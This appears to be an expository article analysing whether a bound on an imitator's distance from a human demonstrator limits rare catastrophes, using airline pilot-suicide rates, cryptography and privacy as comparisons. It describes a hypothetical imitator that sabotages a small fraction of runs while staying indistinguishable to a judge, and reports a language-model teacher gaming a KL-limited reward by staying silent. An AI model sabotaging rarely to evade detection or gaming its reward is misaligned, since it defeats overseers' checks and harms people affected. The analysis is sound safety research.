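# What a bound on an imitator's distance from a human implies about rare catastrophic actions

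## Imitators, demonstrators and the meaning of "close to human"

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that teach a system to act by copying recorded behaviour, usually a person's. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, name robotics, self-driving cars and text generation among its uses. Imitation is attractive because showing a robot how to grasp an object, for example, is easier than writing a reward (a numerical score for good behaviour) that would lead it to learn to grasp by itself.

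An imitator is a system that copies the behaviour of a person, called the demonstrator. Theorists can sometimes prove that the imitator's behaviour is within a small distance, written ε, of the demonstrator's. Some researchers see this as a route to safety. They reason that humans very rarely cause disasters, so a system that provably behaves almost like a human should very rarely cause them either. Whether that follows depends on how distance is defined and on how rarely humans cause disasters.

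### Learning by prediction

The imitator copies a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action given the whole history of earlier actions and observations. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) use the word in this broad sense in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their toy example is a travel agency employee who chooses restaurants for fussy clients. She varies her choices from night to night and could not write down the probabilities she works from. A good imitator has to choose each restaurant about as often as she does, since no single choice is correct.

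Behaviour cloning, the most common form of imitation learning, treats imitation as a prediction problem. Engineers record the demonstrator and train the learner to predict the next action in each recorded situation as accurately as it can. The imitator then acts by sampling from its predictions. Foster and colleagues point out that language modelling can be described the same way, with human writers as the demonstrators and the next fragment of text as the action. The leading commercial models of 2026 are also trained with reinforcement learning, which optimises for reward rather than human likeness, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence about pure imitators.

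In cloning, an early mistake can lead the imitator into situations that the recordings never covered, where it copies less well and makes more mistakes. Online methods try to prevent this by letting the learner consult the demonstrator while it acts.

A typical guarantee for cloning assumes a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a learner that picks one policy from a list of |Π| candidates after seeing n recorded runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's rate of wrong actions, averaged over the situations the demonstrator gets into, is at most a constant times log(|Π|/δ)/n. For a million candidates and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is about 18.4, so about 1,840 recordings bring the bound down to 0.01 times the constant. The guarantee also assumes realizability, which means that the demonstrator's own policy is on the list.

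### Trajectories and events

A trajectory is the whole sequence of observations and actions in one run. The environment (the road, the client, the rest of the world) answers each action with an observation, again according to some probabilities. Multiplying along the run gives the probability of a trajectory τ when the human acts:

P(τ) = product over steps t of [human's probability of action t, given the history] × [environment's probability of observation t, given the history and that action]

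Q(τ) is the probability of the same trajectory when the imitator acts, with the imitator's action probabilities in place of the human's. The environment's factors are the same in both products and cancel in the ratio P(τ)/Q(τ), so any difference between P and Q comes from the choice of actions.

An event is a set of trajectories, and its probability is the sum of theirs. In the travel-agency example, a client quits once the restaurants so far are strong statistical evidence that somebody is ignoring her tastes. The event "the client quits" is the set of all trajectories in which that happens, and no single recommendation has to be responsible. Likewise, let A be the set of all trajectories that contain the catastrophe. Then p = P(A) is its base rate, the probability of the catastrophe when the human acts, and q = Q(A) is its probability when the imitator acts.

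### Four ways to measure the distance

Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(τ) − Q(τ)|

The sum here, as in the formulas below, runs over all trajectories.

Forward KL (KL for Kullback–Leibler) averages, over the human's behaviour, the logarithm of how many times likelier that behaviour is from the human than from the imitator:

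KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(τ) log [P(τ)/Q(τ)]

Reverse KL swaps the roles and averages over the imitator's own behaviour:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(τ) log [Q(τ)/P(τ)]

Squared Hellinger distance adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities:

H²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²

A coin flip is the simplest trajectory, with one step and two outcomes. The table compares two pairs of coins, using natural logarithms. In the first pair, the human's coin is fair and the imitator's lands heads 60% of the time. In the second, the human's coin lands heads 0.1% of the time and the imitator's 1%.

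| Measure | Heads: human 0.5, imitator 0.6 | Heads: human 0.001, imitator 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1000 | 0.0090 |
| Forward KL | 0.0204 | 0.0067 |
| Reverse KL | 0.0201 | 0.0141 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.0101 | 0.0047 |

The second pair is closer than the first on every measure, although the second imitator throws heads ten times as often as the human and the first only 1.2 times as often. The two KLs nearly agree for the first pair but differ by a factor of two for the second. This is because heads has a large log ratio (log 10) in the second pair, and reverse KL averages over the imitator's flips, which contain more heads than the human's.

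Forward KL matters most in practice because ordinary training reduces it. Behaviour cloning usually minimises the log loss, the average of −log Q(τ) over recorded human behaviour. Over the human's full distribution, that average equals the entropy of P (the human's own unpredictability) plus KL(P‖Q). Training cannot change the entropy, so reducing the log loss over the full distribution reduces forward KL by the same amount. Reverse KL has no such direct link to training. It is infinite whenever the imitator can do something the human never does, and recordings of the human alone are not enough to compute it. Many recent imitation theorems use squared Hellinger distance, which never exceeds 2.

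Cohen and colleagues write of "the KL divergence from imitator to demonstrator", but other writers use phrases like this for either order, so only the formula shows which direction is meant.

### From whole distributions to a single event

A guarantee about P and Q covers everything the imitator might do. To learn something about one disaster, throw away all detail about a run except whether it belongs to A. The human then becomes a coin that lands heads with probability p, and the imitator a coin that lands heads with probability q. Information theorists have a result for this step, the data-processing inequality: discarding or merging data can never make two sources easier to tell apart. For each of the four measures, the divergence between the whole distributions is at least the divergence between the two coins. For forward KL,

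KL(P‖Q) ≥ d(p‖q), where d(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The proof takes one line. The total splits exactly into parts:

KL(P‖Q) = d(p‖q) + p × [KL between the two distributions given that A happens] + (1 − p) × [KL between them given that it does not]

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last two terms cannot increase the right-hand side. Swapping P with Q and p with q gives the version for reverse KL. The bound for total variation follows directly from its definition as the largest difference between an event's probabilities under P and Q. For squared Hellinger distance, the bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

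The inequality limits the gap on every event when the imitator is close to the human overall, but agreement on one event doesn't limit the gap on others. Suppose the human tosses two fair coins, while the imitator tosses one and sets the other to match. The total variation between them is ½. The event "the first coin shows heads" has probability ½ under both, so the gap is zero. The event "the coins match" has probability ½ under the human and 1 under the imitator, a gap equal to the total variation. Given p and an upper bound ε on one of the divergences, the remaining step is to solve for the largest q that the inequality allows.

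### Why copying people looks safe

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitation learners probably won't cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and they argue that very few who did would then accept extinction. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell from one, whereas an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well. Most of the objections they answer concern a subroutine inside the imitator that hijacks its behaviour, and that dispute is more about how such systems fail than about the size of ε. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda pursue the same idea as a theorem, in which an event that would have been unlikely if the demonstrator had acted the whole time should remain unlikely when the imitator acts. Both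 arguments require p to be tiny to begin with.

### How rare is a human catastrophe?

If nobody has ever caused a particular kind of disaster, historical records give at most an upper bound on its rate. Airline pilots are a better test case because they occasionally crash aircraft on purpose and aviation keeps unusually good records.

Kenedi (2016), in *Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft*, searched medical databases, accident reports and news coverage up to April 2015 and found six cases in which the pilot of a passenger airliner was the perpetrator, three of them labelled "probable". The earliest was in 1982. Insurance Journal (2022) lists two more. Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 vanished in 2014, and somebody probably steered it off course deliberately. A China Eastern jet dived into a hillside in 2022, killing all 132 people aboard.

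Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) gives 998 million jet departures from 1959 to 2025. One of the eight aircraft was a turboprop, which that total excludes. The other seven make about 7 deliberate crashes per billion flights, or one per 143 million. Fatal accidents are about 25 times as common, at one per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association.

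The figure of 7 per billion is uncertain, partly because it is unclear which crashes to count. Without the "probable" and disputed cases, three jets remain and the rate falls to 3 per billion. Kenedi regards the identified cases as a lower limit, because investigators tend to find suicide only when the evidence is indisputable. China has not published a final report on the 2022 crash. In May 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board released flight-recorder data showing that the fuel to both engines was cut off in flight. In *Both engines shut off and cockpit struggle came before 2022 China plane* (2026), a former investigator told WTOP News that the data had the earmarks of a cockpit struggle but were "not conclusive". The 2025 Air India crash also had no final report in May 2026. Investigators were then leaning towards deliberate pilot action, according to The Straits Times' *Probe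 into fatal China Eastern plane crash points to a deliberate fuel*. Counting that crash would raise the rate to 8 per billion.

Even if all seven classifications were certain, chance would add further uncertainty, since a standard 95% interval for a count of seven runs from 2.8 to 14.4. The rate also depends on the unit. Using Boeing's total of 1,969 million flight-hours, 7 per billion flights is equivalent to 3.6 per billion flight-hours. The choice of period matters less. Intersec's *Pilot Mass-Murder Suicides* cites an IATA estimate of 601 million flights between the start of 2004 and June 2022. Four of the crashes fall in that period, which again gives about 7 per billion flights, or half that without the two disputed ones.

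The rate also depends on the environment, not just the pilots. In five of Kenedi's six cases the perpetrator was alone in the cockpit. In the sixth, over Tokyo Bay in 1982, the first officer and the flight engineer wrestled the captain for the controls, and 147 people survived while 24 died. In a case too recent for any of these counts, prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates allege that a flydubai co-pilot attacked his captain with an emergency axe on 30 September 2026, intending to crash the plane into the airport at Tel Aviv. Hindustan Times' *Flydubai incident probe* reports that another pilot, a crew member and several passengers overpowered him, and the aircraft landed safely. The flight adds nothing to the rate because it did not crash, but it might have crashed if nobody in the cabin had been there to help. In the notation above, p depends on both the human's policy and the environment,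 so the same person has a different base rate in a different cockpit.

Suppose p is a round 10⁻⁹ per task, or one disaster in a billion tasks, which is a little below the airline figure. Suppose also that the guarantee is ε = 0.01, in whichever measure a given theorem supplies. If ε is a total variation distance, it equals the gap between a fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time. An observer would need about ten thousand flips for a one-point excess of heads to be two standard deviations above chance. Such an imitator is an excellent copy by everyday standards, but its ε is ten million times larger than p.

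## Total variation gives an additive bound, which says little about near-zero risks

If the total variation between the human and the imitator is at most ε, their probabilities of the catastrophic event A differ by at most ε, so

q ≤ p + ε

This bound is additive, so the imitator's probability can exceed p by up to ε, however small p is. That works well for common events. If a human driver scrapes the car on 5% of trips and ε is 0.01, the imitator scrapes it on at most 6%. For a disaster with p = 10⁻⁹, the same ε gives a ceiling of 0.010000001, about ten million times the human's rate.

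### An imitator that reaches the ceiling

A cleverer proof could not lower the ceiling, because there are imitators that reach it. Suppose the imitator flips a biased coin at the start of each run. With probability 1 − ε it copies the human perfectly until the run ends. With probability ε it follows the policy of a saboteur, who always causes the disaster. If D is the saboteur's distribution over trajectories, then

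Q = (1 − ε)P + εD

For any event B, Q(B) − P(B) = ε[D(B) − P(B)], and the bracket lies between −1 and 1. The gap therefore never exceeds ε, and the imitator satisfies the guarantee. Its probability of disaster is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε = p + ε − εp

This is εp below the ceiling, or 10⁻¹¹ in the example. The saboteur can also behave exactly like the human until the last step, so the early part of a run may show no sign of sabotage.

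The example assumes that every sabotage attempt succeeds. Where other people can intervene, as the crew did over Tokyo Bay in 1982, some attempts fail. If half of them fail, this imitator's disaster rate drops to about 0.005, or five million times the human's.

Coupling, a way of pairing up the runs of two systems, also shows why the bound is so loose. *Lower bounds for trace reconstruction* (2018), a paper on recovering a string from damaged copies, mentions coupling among the standard facts about total variation. If the distance is 0.01, the imitator's runs can be paired with the human's so that 99% of the pairs are identical, but the distance doesn't tell us what happens in the other 1%.

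Imitation theorists also use mixtures of this form to model ordinary errors. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imperfect demonstrator who, at each step, follows a good policy with probability 1 − η and some other distribution over actions with probability η. The second distribution represents errors such as typos in human text or a teacher model's occasional mistakes. Whether a trained imitator's errors could amount to sabotage depends on how learning goes wrong. Total variation can't be used to determine this because it gives every kind of error the same weight.

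### How small ε would have to be

To guarantee that q is at most twice p, ε must be no larger than p. For a disaster with p = 10⁻⁹, the total variation must therefore be at most 10⁻⁹.

Recent theorems usually bound squared Hellinger distance instead, but near zero this makes little difference. Write h for the squared Hellinger distance between P and Q. By the data-processing inequality, (√q − √p)² ≤ h, and therefore

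q ≤ (√p + √h)²

With h = 0.01 and p = 10⁻⁹, the ceiling on q is 0.010006, almost the same as before. To guarantee that q is at most 2p, h must be at most 0.17p, or 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

That figure determines how much data is needed. Foster and colleagues proved that behaviour cloning with log loss brings the squared Hellinger distance between whole trajectory distributions down to about log(|Π|/δ)/n, ignoring a constant. With the logarithm of 18.4 from the earlier example, n is about 107 billion recorded runs, roughly a hundred times the number of jet departures since 1959. A human with p = 10⁻⁹ would cause about a hundred disasters in that many runs, so this guarantee becomes useful only once the recordings are likely to contain many examples of the disaster.

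### Why a judge might not notice

People often assess an imitator by checking whether anyone can tell its behaviour from a person's. Suppose a judge sees m independent runs, all from the human or all from the imitator with equal probability, and has to guess which. The best judge is right with probability ½ + ½TVₘ, where TVₘ is the total variation between the two distributions over sets of m runs. TVₘ is at most mε, because replacing the human runs with imitator runs one at a time adds at most ε per replacement. If ε = 0.01, no judge can guess correctly from a single run with probability above 50.5%.

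A judge can be right three times out of four only if TVₘ is at least ½, which takes at least 1/(2ε) runs. The table lists this minimum number of runs alongside the upper bound on the disaster rate, for p = 10⁻⁹.

| ε | Ceiling on q | Ceiling as a multiple of p | Fewest runs for a judge to be right 3 times in 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | about 10⁻² | 10 million | 50 |
| 10⁻⁴ | about 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 | 5,000 |
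| 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁻⁶ | 1,001 | 500,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 | 500 million |

In the third row, a judge who studied a thousand runs would correctly guess whether they came from the imitator or the human at most 50.05% of the time, yet the imitator could be causing disasters a thousand times as often as the human.

These are minimum numbers, and some differences take many more samples to detect. According to *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024), the number of samples needed to tell two distributions apart is one over their squared Hellinger distance, up to constant factors. Squared Hellinger distance is at most twice the total variation, a fact used in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026), and at least the total variation squared. For a total variation of ε, the number of samples is therefore between about 1/(2ε) and 1/ε², or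 between 50 and 10,000 when ε is 0.01. The coin that lands heads 51% of the time is at the upper end of this range.

The sabotaging imitator is near the fast end, since a judge who knows what to look for can wait for a disaster. Such a judge is right 59% of the time after 20 runs and 75% of the time after 69. However, the judge learns very little until the disaster happens. All the other runs follow the human's distribution exactly, so inspecting them more closely does not help. A long series of clean runs is evidence against sabotage only because a sabotaging imitator would probably have caused a disaster by then.

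### Bounded and unbounded losses

Total variation also limits the difference between average losses. Let L be the loss in a run, somewhere between 0 and a worst case M. In moving from P to Q, the most harmful change shifts a probability of ε from runs with no loss to runs with loss M. This gives

average loss of the imitator ≤ average loss of the human + εM

*Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) describes the general version, for the expected value of any function, as a well-known property of total variation.

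The extra term matters little when M is small. If the worst thing a customer-service imitator can do is issue an undeserved $50 refund, an ε of 0.01 adds at most 50 cents to the expected loss per conversation. On an airliner carrying 132 people, like the China Eastern flight, the same ε allows up to 1.32 additional expected deaths per flight. A human pilot who deliberately crashes with probability p = 10⁻⁹ per flight causes 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ expected deaths per flight, or about one death per 7.6 million flights.

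Imitation theorems also depend on the worst case. Foster and colleagues assume that the total reward in a run lies between 0 and R, and their bounds on lost reward grow in proportion to R. Sriraman and colleagues note that when a language model solves maths problems, the reward can be just right or wrong, so R = 1. The theorems cannot do much better in general, because for any two policies, as Sriraman and colleagues recall from the earlier work, some reward function makes the gap as large as the Hellinger bound, up to constants. A designer who knew that the real reward function was mild would have little to worry about, but when catastrophes are possible, R is enormous.

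Cohen and colleagues argue that treating losses as bounded ignores how much worse rare events can be. People put up with things that happen one time in ten, and one-in-a-hundred events can be meaningfully worse. Devastating events mostly stay below 1%, because humans take care to avoid them. Cohen and colleagues write that as the probability shrinks, "a loss function should countenance steadily larger losses", so a large loss is tolerable only if its probability is small. They would worry much less about an event whose probability rises from 1% to 2% than about one whose probability rises from 10⁻⁹ to 1%. Total variation treats the two changes almost identically, since both add about 0.01.

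As a crude model, suppose that an event with probability p under the human causes a loss of 1/p, so that every event contributes exactly 1 to the human's average loss. If the total variation distance is at most ε, the same event can contribute as much as (p + ε)/p = 1 + ε/p under the imitator. With ε = 0.01, that is 1.02 for an event that happens half the time and about ten million for one that happens once in a billion runs. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda do not propose this formula, but they present their theorem as an answer to the same concern.

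### Lessons from cryptography and privacy

Cryptographers have long dealt with the same problem. They call total variation "statistical distance", and the rare event they care about is an attacker's success, such as forging a signature. A security proof often starts with an ideal scheme that draws its random numbers from a perfect distribution, while the real program uses an approximation. If the statistical distance between the two is Δ, the attacker's chance of success against the real scheme is at most Δ higher than against the ideal one.

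Bai, Lepoint and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Security Proofs in Lattice-Based Cryptography*, point out that the additive bound is useful only if the statistical distance Δ is smaller than any success probability the proof has to handle. Cryptographers often require that probability to be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter (a number, such as 128 or 192, that sets how hard the scheme should be to break). In that case, Δ has to be negligible too.

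The worked example is BLISS, a signature scheme whose signing program looks up probabilities in a stored table. Each probability must be stored with enough binary digits that rounding reduces security by at most one bit, meaning that it at most doubles the attacker's chance of success. This is the same criterion as keeping q within twice p. At security level 192, the proof by statistical distance needs 192 digits, which corresponds to a relative rounding error of about 10⁻⁵⁸. A proof using KL divergence needs 97, and one that bounds the ratio between the two distributions needs 57 to 79, depending on how many signatures the attacker can collect.

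BLISS can halve its rounding error with only 21 more bits of memory, one for each entry in its table. An imitator's ε comes from learning, and under bounds like log(|Π|/δ)/n, halving it takes twice as many recordings.

Even cryptographers can't always get the statistical distance low enough. Falcon is a signature scheme that the US standards institute NIST selected for protection against quantum computers. *Quantum Oracle Distribution Switching and Applications to FALCON and Ring Signatures* (Beckmann and Majenz, 2026) reports that Falcon's sampler has a statistical distance of about 2⁻³⁴, or 6 × 10⁻¹¹, and describes this as "far too large for standard proof techniques". That distance is about 170 million times smaller than an ε of 0.01. Falcon's existing security proof relies on Rényi divergence, which limits ratios of probabilities, instead of statistical distance.

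Differential privacy, a guarantee that published statistics reveal little about any one person, also has an additive term. The most common version promises that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a fixed factor, plus a small amount δ. (This δ is unrelated to the failure probability in learning bounds.) *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) describes two very different ways a system can meet this same guarantee. Privacy may weaken gradually, with worse leaks increasingly unlikely, or the system may reveal the person's secret completely with probability δ. The standard advice is therefore to make δ much smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of people in the data. With a million people and δ = 0.01, the worst case would expose about ten thousand of them.

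### A ceiling is not a forecast

The additive bound is only an upper limit on q. Most ways of being 0.01 away from a human have nothing to do with disasters. In a task where heads and tails are equally harmless, an imitator that throws heads 51% of the time instead of 50% has ε = 0.01 and q = p. So 0.01 is not an estimate of q, and the bound is not evidence that imitators are dangerous. Similarly, Falcon's large statistical distance did not make it insecure, but it meant that the proof of security had to use a different measure.

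The objection removes a reason for alarm but doesn't show that the imitator is safe. Let s be the share of the allowance ε that goes towards disaster, so that q = p + sε. The sabotaging imitator has s of almost 1, and the harmless coin-thrower has s = 0. With ε = 0.01 and p = 10⁻⁹, keeping q within twice p requires s to be at most p/ε = 10⁻⁷. The defender has to show that s is that small, and a total variation guarantee doesn't help show it.

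Being fairly sure that s is zero is not enough, either. If the defender gives that a 99.9% chance and the sabotage case a 0.1% chance, the weighted average of q over the two cases is about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the human's rate.

The same gap affects Cohen and Hutter's argument that a system which let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation of a person. The argument holds for a system that would do so in every run, since its distance from the human is close to 1. But a system that would do so in one run out of a hundred can be within 0.01 of the human, and a judge who saw a single run could hardly do better than guess whether it came from the system or the human. Their conclusion therefore needs either an ε close to p or a reason to expect s to be tiny. Their replies to the objections about hijacking subroutines, if they succeed, provide such a reason.

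## What a KL bound allows, in each direction

A bound on total variation allows all of an imitator's error to consist of disasters. A bound on KL divergence might do better, because KL depends on the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions give an event, and this ratio is extreme for a disaster that the imitator causes far more often than the human. Whether this helps depends on the direction of the divergence.

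As before, treat the human and the imitator as coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. By the data-processing inequality, if the forward KL is at most ε, then d(p‖q) ≤ ε, and if the reverse KL is at most ε, then d(q‖p) ≤ ε. For a fixed p, both expressions are zero at q = p and increase as q rises above p, so each inequality sets a maximum value of q.

That value is the best possible bound that uses only p and ε, because two coins that land heads with probabilities p and the largest allowed q satisfy the guarantee exactly. *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error* (Issa, Esposito and Gastpar, 2019) proves this for reverse KL, in a study of how often a learning algorithm does much worse on new data than on its training data. The coin argument also works for forward KL.

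### Forward KL

Suppose the human never causes the disaster, so p = 0. The first term of d(p‖q) vanishes, which leaves ln[1/(1 − q)] ≤ ε, and therefore

q ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)

For small ε, the right-hand side is just under ε. With ε = 0.01 it is 0.00995, half a percent below the ceiling from total variation.

The saboteur from the previous section shows why a bound on forward KL does so little to rule out sabotage. If the imitator sabotages a fraction s of its runs, each run the human could produce is 1 − s times as likely under the imitator, so the forward KL is −ln(1 − s). Forward KL averages over the human's runs, and the human never sabotages, so the sabotaged runs don't appear in the average. Sabotage changes forward KL only by taking probability from ordinary runs, and the value would be the same if the missing 1% had gone to something harmless that the human also never does.

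A small positive p hardly changes the answer. Expanding the two-coin formula gives

d(p‖q) = p ln[(1 − q)/q] − ln(1 − q) − b(p)

where b(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of the human's coin. If q is at most ½, the first term on the right cannot be negative. Issa and colleagues drop it and rearrange to get

q ≤ 1 − e^(−ε − b(p))

For p = 10⁻⁹, b(p) is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ and the ceiling is 0.00995019, while solving the inequality numerically gives 0.00995018. The forward KL bound is therefore additive in practice, and it allows the imitator to cause disasters nearly ten million times as often as the human.

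### Pinsker's inequality makes it look worse

Many proofs use Pinsker's inequality to bound total variation by √(KL/2), which holds for either direction of KL. With a KL of 0.01, this gives q ≤ p + 0.0707. For a human who never causes the disaster, that bound is about seven times the exact ceiling of 0.00995.

Pinsker's inequality is much more accurate for common events than for rare ones. If the human's coin is fair, a forward KL of 0.01 allows the imitator's coin to land heads up to 57.04% of the time, and Pinsker's limit is 57.07%. Near p = ½, d(p‖q) grows with the square of the gap between p and q, so a gap of 0.07 produces a divergence of only about 0.01. At p = 0, the divergence is roughly equal to the gap, so a divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of only about 0.01.

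A refined version of Pinsker's inequality covers both cases. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses it to limit an unknown probability, given how often the event occurred in a sample. In the notation used here it reads

q ≤ p + √(2pε) + 2ε

For p = 10⁻⁹ and ε = 0.01, the square-root term is only 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ and the ceiling is about 0.02, twice the exact value. As p shrinks, the first two terms of the formula go to zero and 2ε remains.

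### Squared Hellinger distance

The previous section's bound for squared Hellinger distance left out the contribution from runs without a disaster. Including it lowers the ceiling slightly. If p = 0 and the squared Hellinger distance is at most h, then

q ≤ 1 − (1 − h/2)² = h − h²/4

With h = 0.01 this is 0.009975, and for p = 10⁻⁹ the exact ceiling is 0.00998. As with KL, a general-purpose inequality gives a much weaker result. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, derive the bound q ≤ p + √(h(1 − h/4)) and credit it to Lucien Le Cam. For the same h and p, it allows q to reach 0.0999, about ten times the exact ceiling.

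Foster and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for behaviour cloning, in which the constant left out earlier is 2. They did so by showing that minimising log loss on recorded runs is the same as choosing the policy that makes those runs most likely. For a million candidate policies and δ = 0.01, about 3,700 recordings guarantee h ≤ 0.01, and so a disaster rate of at most about 1%.

They explain in a footnote that they bound Hellinger distance rather than KL because log loss has no upper limit, and they can still prove guarantees with Hellinger distance. Forward KL can be infinite even for a good imitator. If a pilot would deliberately crash once in a billion flights, and an imitator copies him perfectly except that it never would, the forward KL between them is infinite. This is because the imitator gives probability zero to something the pilot sometimes does. The squared Hellinger distance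 is only about 10⁻⁹. The imitator is also safer than the pilot, so a large forward KL does not necessarily mean danger.

### Reverse KL

Reverse KL averages over the imitator's own runs, so the disasters it causes do count. The two-coin formula is now

d(q‖p) = q ln(1/p) + (1 − q) ln[1/(1 − p)] − b(q)

The second term is never negative, and b(q), the entropy of the imitator's coin, is at most ln 2 (its value for a fair coin). Dropping the second term and replacing b(q) with ln 2 gives ε ≥ q ln(1/p) − ln 2, or

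q ≤ (ε + ln 2)/ln(1/p)

Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove a more general version of this bound, which covers averages over many events. Unlike the bounds above, it falls towards zero as p does. But at p = 10⁻⁹, ln(1/p) is 20.7 and the bound is 0.034, which is higher than the 0.01 that total variation gives for the same ε.

Solving d(q‖p) = 0.01 numerically at p = 10⁻⁹ gives q = 7.9 × 10⁻⁴, or one run in about 1,260. The shortcut is inaccurate because it uses ln 2 (0.693) for the entropy b(q), which is only 0.0065 at this q, so it overstates the entropy by a factor of about a hundred. Replacing ln 2 with 0.0065 in the formula also gives 7.9 × 10⁻⁴.

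Other convenient formulas do better than the shortcut but remain well above the exact answer:

| Bound on q from reverse KL | Ceiling at ε = 0.01, p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|
| (ε + ln 2)/ln(1/p) | 0.034 |
| p + √(ε/ln(1/p)), a refined Pinsker bound from Gerchinovitz and colleagues | 0.022 |
| 2(p + ε) | 0.020 |
| Closed form from Issa and colleagues | 0.0054 |
| Exact solution | 0.00079 |

The simple bound 2(p + ε) comes from *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* (2025). The bound never falls below 2ε, however rare the event, so it doesn't capture the one advantage of reverse KL. A computer can solve the exact inequality in a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to use any of the approximations when judging a particular system.

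### Why rarity helps so little

The exact ceiling of 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ is about 13 times lower than the forward KL ceiling, but still 795,000 times the human's rate, p. If p falls a thousandfold, to 10⁻¹², the ceiling falls by only about a third, to 5.2 × 10⁻⁴.

The reason is that KL is an average of logarithms. In the worst case at p = 10⁻⁹, one imitator run in 1,260 contains a disaster that is 795,000 times likelier under the imitator than under the human. The logarithm of 795,000 is 13.6. Multiplied by the probability of such a run, it adds 0.0108 to the average, while the remaining runs, each very slightly less likely under the imitator, subtract 0.0008. The total is 0.01. When p is small and ε is well below 1, the ceiling satisfies

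q ≈ ε/[ln(q/p) − 1]

so making the disaster a thousand times rarer for the human adds only 6.9 (the logarithm of 1,000) to the bracket.

To bring q below one in a million with ε = 0.01, the bracket would have to reach 10,000. This requires p to be about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁹, roughly the chance of guessing a 4,349-digit number at random.

*Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) describes the limitation more generally. Reverse KL controls only the mean of the log likelihood ratio, but a useful guarantee about rare events has to control all of the ratio's moments, including those that depend on a few extreme values. In the paper's comparisons, the KL-based bound was better for events with a probability close to 1, but bounds based on Rényi divergence were better once events were rare enough.

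The worst case for reverse KL requires the imitator to cause disasters in the same ways as the human. The divergence between whole distributions equals d(q‖p) plus further terms, one of which is q times the divergence between the imitator's disaster runs and the human's. If the imitator's disasters differ from the human's, this term counts toward ε and leaves less for d(q‖p). If they all belong to a type that makes up one in a thousand of the human's disasters, for example, the relevant base rate is 10⁻¹² rather than 10⁻⁹, and the ceiling on q is 5.2 × 10⁻⁴. Even for strange new kinds of disaster, however, the bound improves only logarithmically as the base rate falls.

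### A true zero and a tiny number

If p is exactly zero, any positive q makes the reverse KL infinite, so a finite reverse KL guarantees that q is also zero. With p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and ε = 0.01, q can still be as high as 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about one run in 22,000. The upper limit on q approaches zero continuously as p does, but so slowly that no p anyone could estimate in practice is small enough to give the same protection.

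It therefore matters whether p is really zero. Sometimes the environment rules the disaster out, for instance because the system has no connection to the dangerous equipment. The imitator then cannot cause it either, and no divergence bound is needed. Otherwise p is zero only if the human would never choose the fatal action in any situation, and records cannot establish that. All six airline cases that Kenedi found happened in 1982 or later, so an analyst in 1981 might have concluded that pilots never deliberately crash airliners.

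In practice, neural networks usually give every available action some positive probability. If any sequence of actions could cause the disaster, such an imitator has q > 0, so its reverse KL from a human with p = 0 is infinite. A finite bound on the reverse KL would rule out the disaster, but this kind of imitator cannot satisfy one.

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) study systems that maximise a reward while staying close, in KL, to a "base policy" that imitates people. They measure KL(new policy‖base policy), which is reverse KL with the base policy in the human's place. They correctly point out that outcomes that are impossible under the base policy remain impossible if this KL is finite. They also write that the method ensures unlikely bad outcomes "remain very unlikely". Whether they do depends on the size of the KL, and one run in 1,260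 is a high rate for an airline crash.

How likely a rare event can become depends much more strongly on the KL limit when the limit is loose. To make an event of probability p certain, the new policy needs a KL of at least ln(1/p), which is 20.7 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when p = 10⁻⁹. A limit of 10 nats lets the probability of such an event rise to 52%, and a limit of 20 nats lets it rise to 97%. A limit above 20.7 nats doesn't restrict the probability at all.

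Cohen and colleagues tested limits of this size in the same 2024 paper. They trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded, and limited the KL from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. The teacher learned that it could reliably get a middling reward by saying nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral. With 20 nats, it could go silent almost from the start. With 10, it used nearly the whole limit on the same strategy and succeeded only part of the time. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, 10 nats are enough to make a one-in-22,000 event certain. The researchers doubted that the teacher kept answering with silence in even one in 22,000 of the training conversations, and concluded that the trained model was probably further from the human data than from the original model.

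### Training controls the forward direction

The same paper uses two coins to show how the directions differ. The trusted human's coin never lands heads, while the imitator's lands heads with probability ε/2, or 0.5% if ε = 0.01. The forward KL is then −ln(0.995), about 0.005, which is within the limit, but the reverse KL is infinite.

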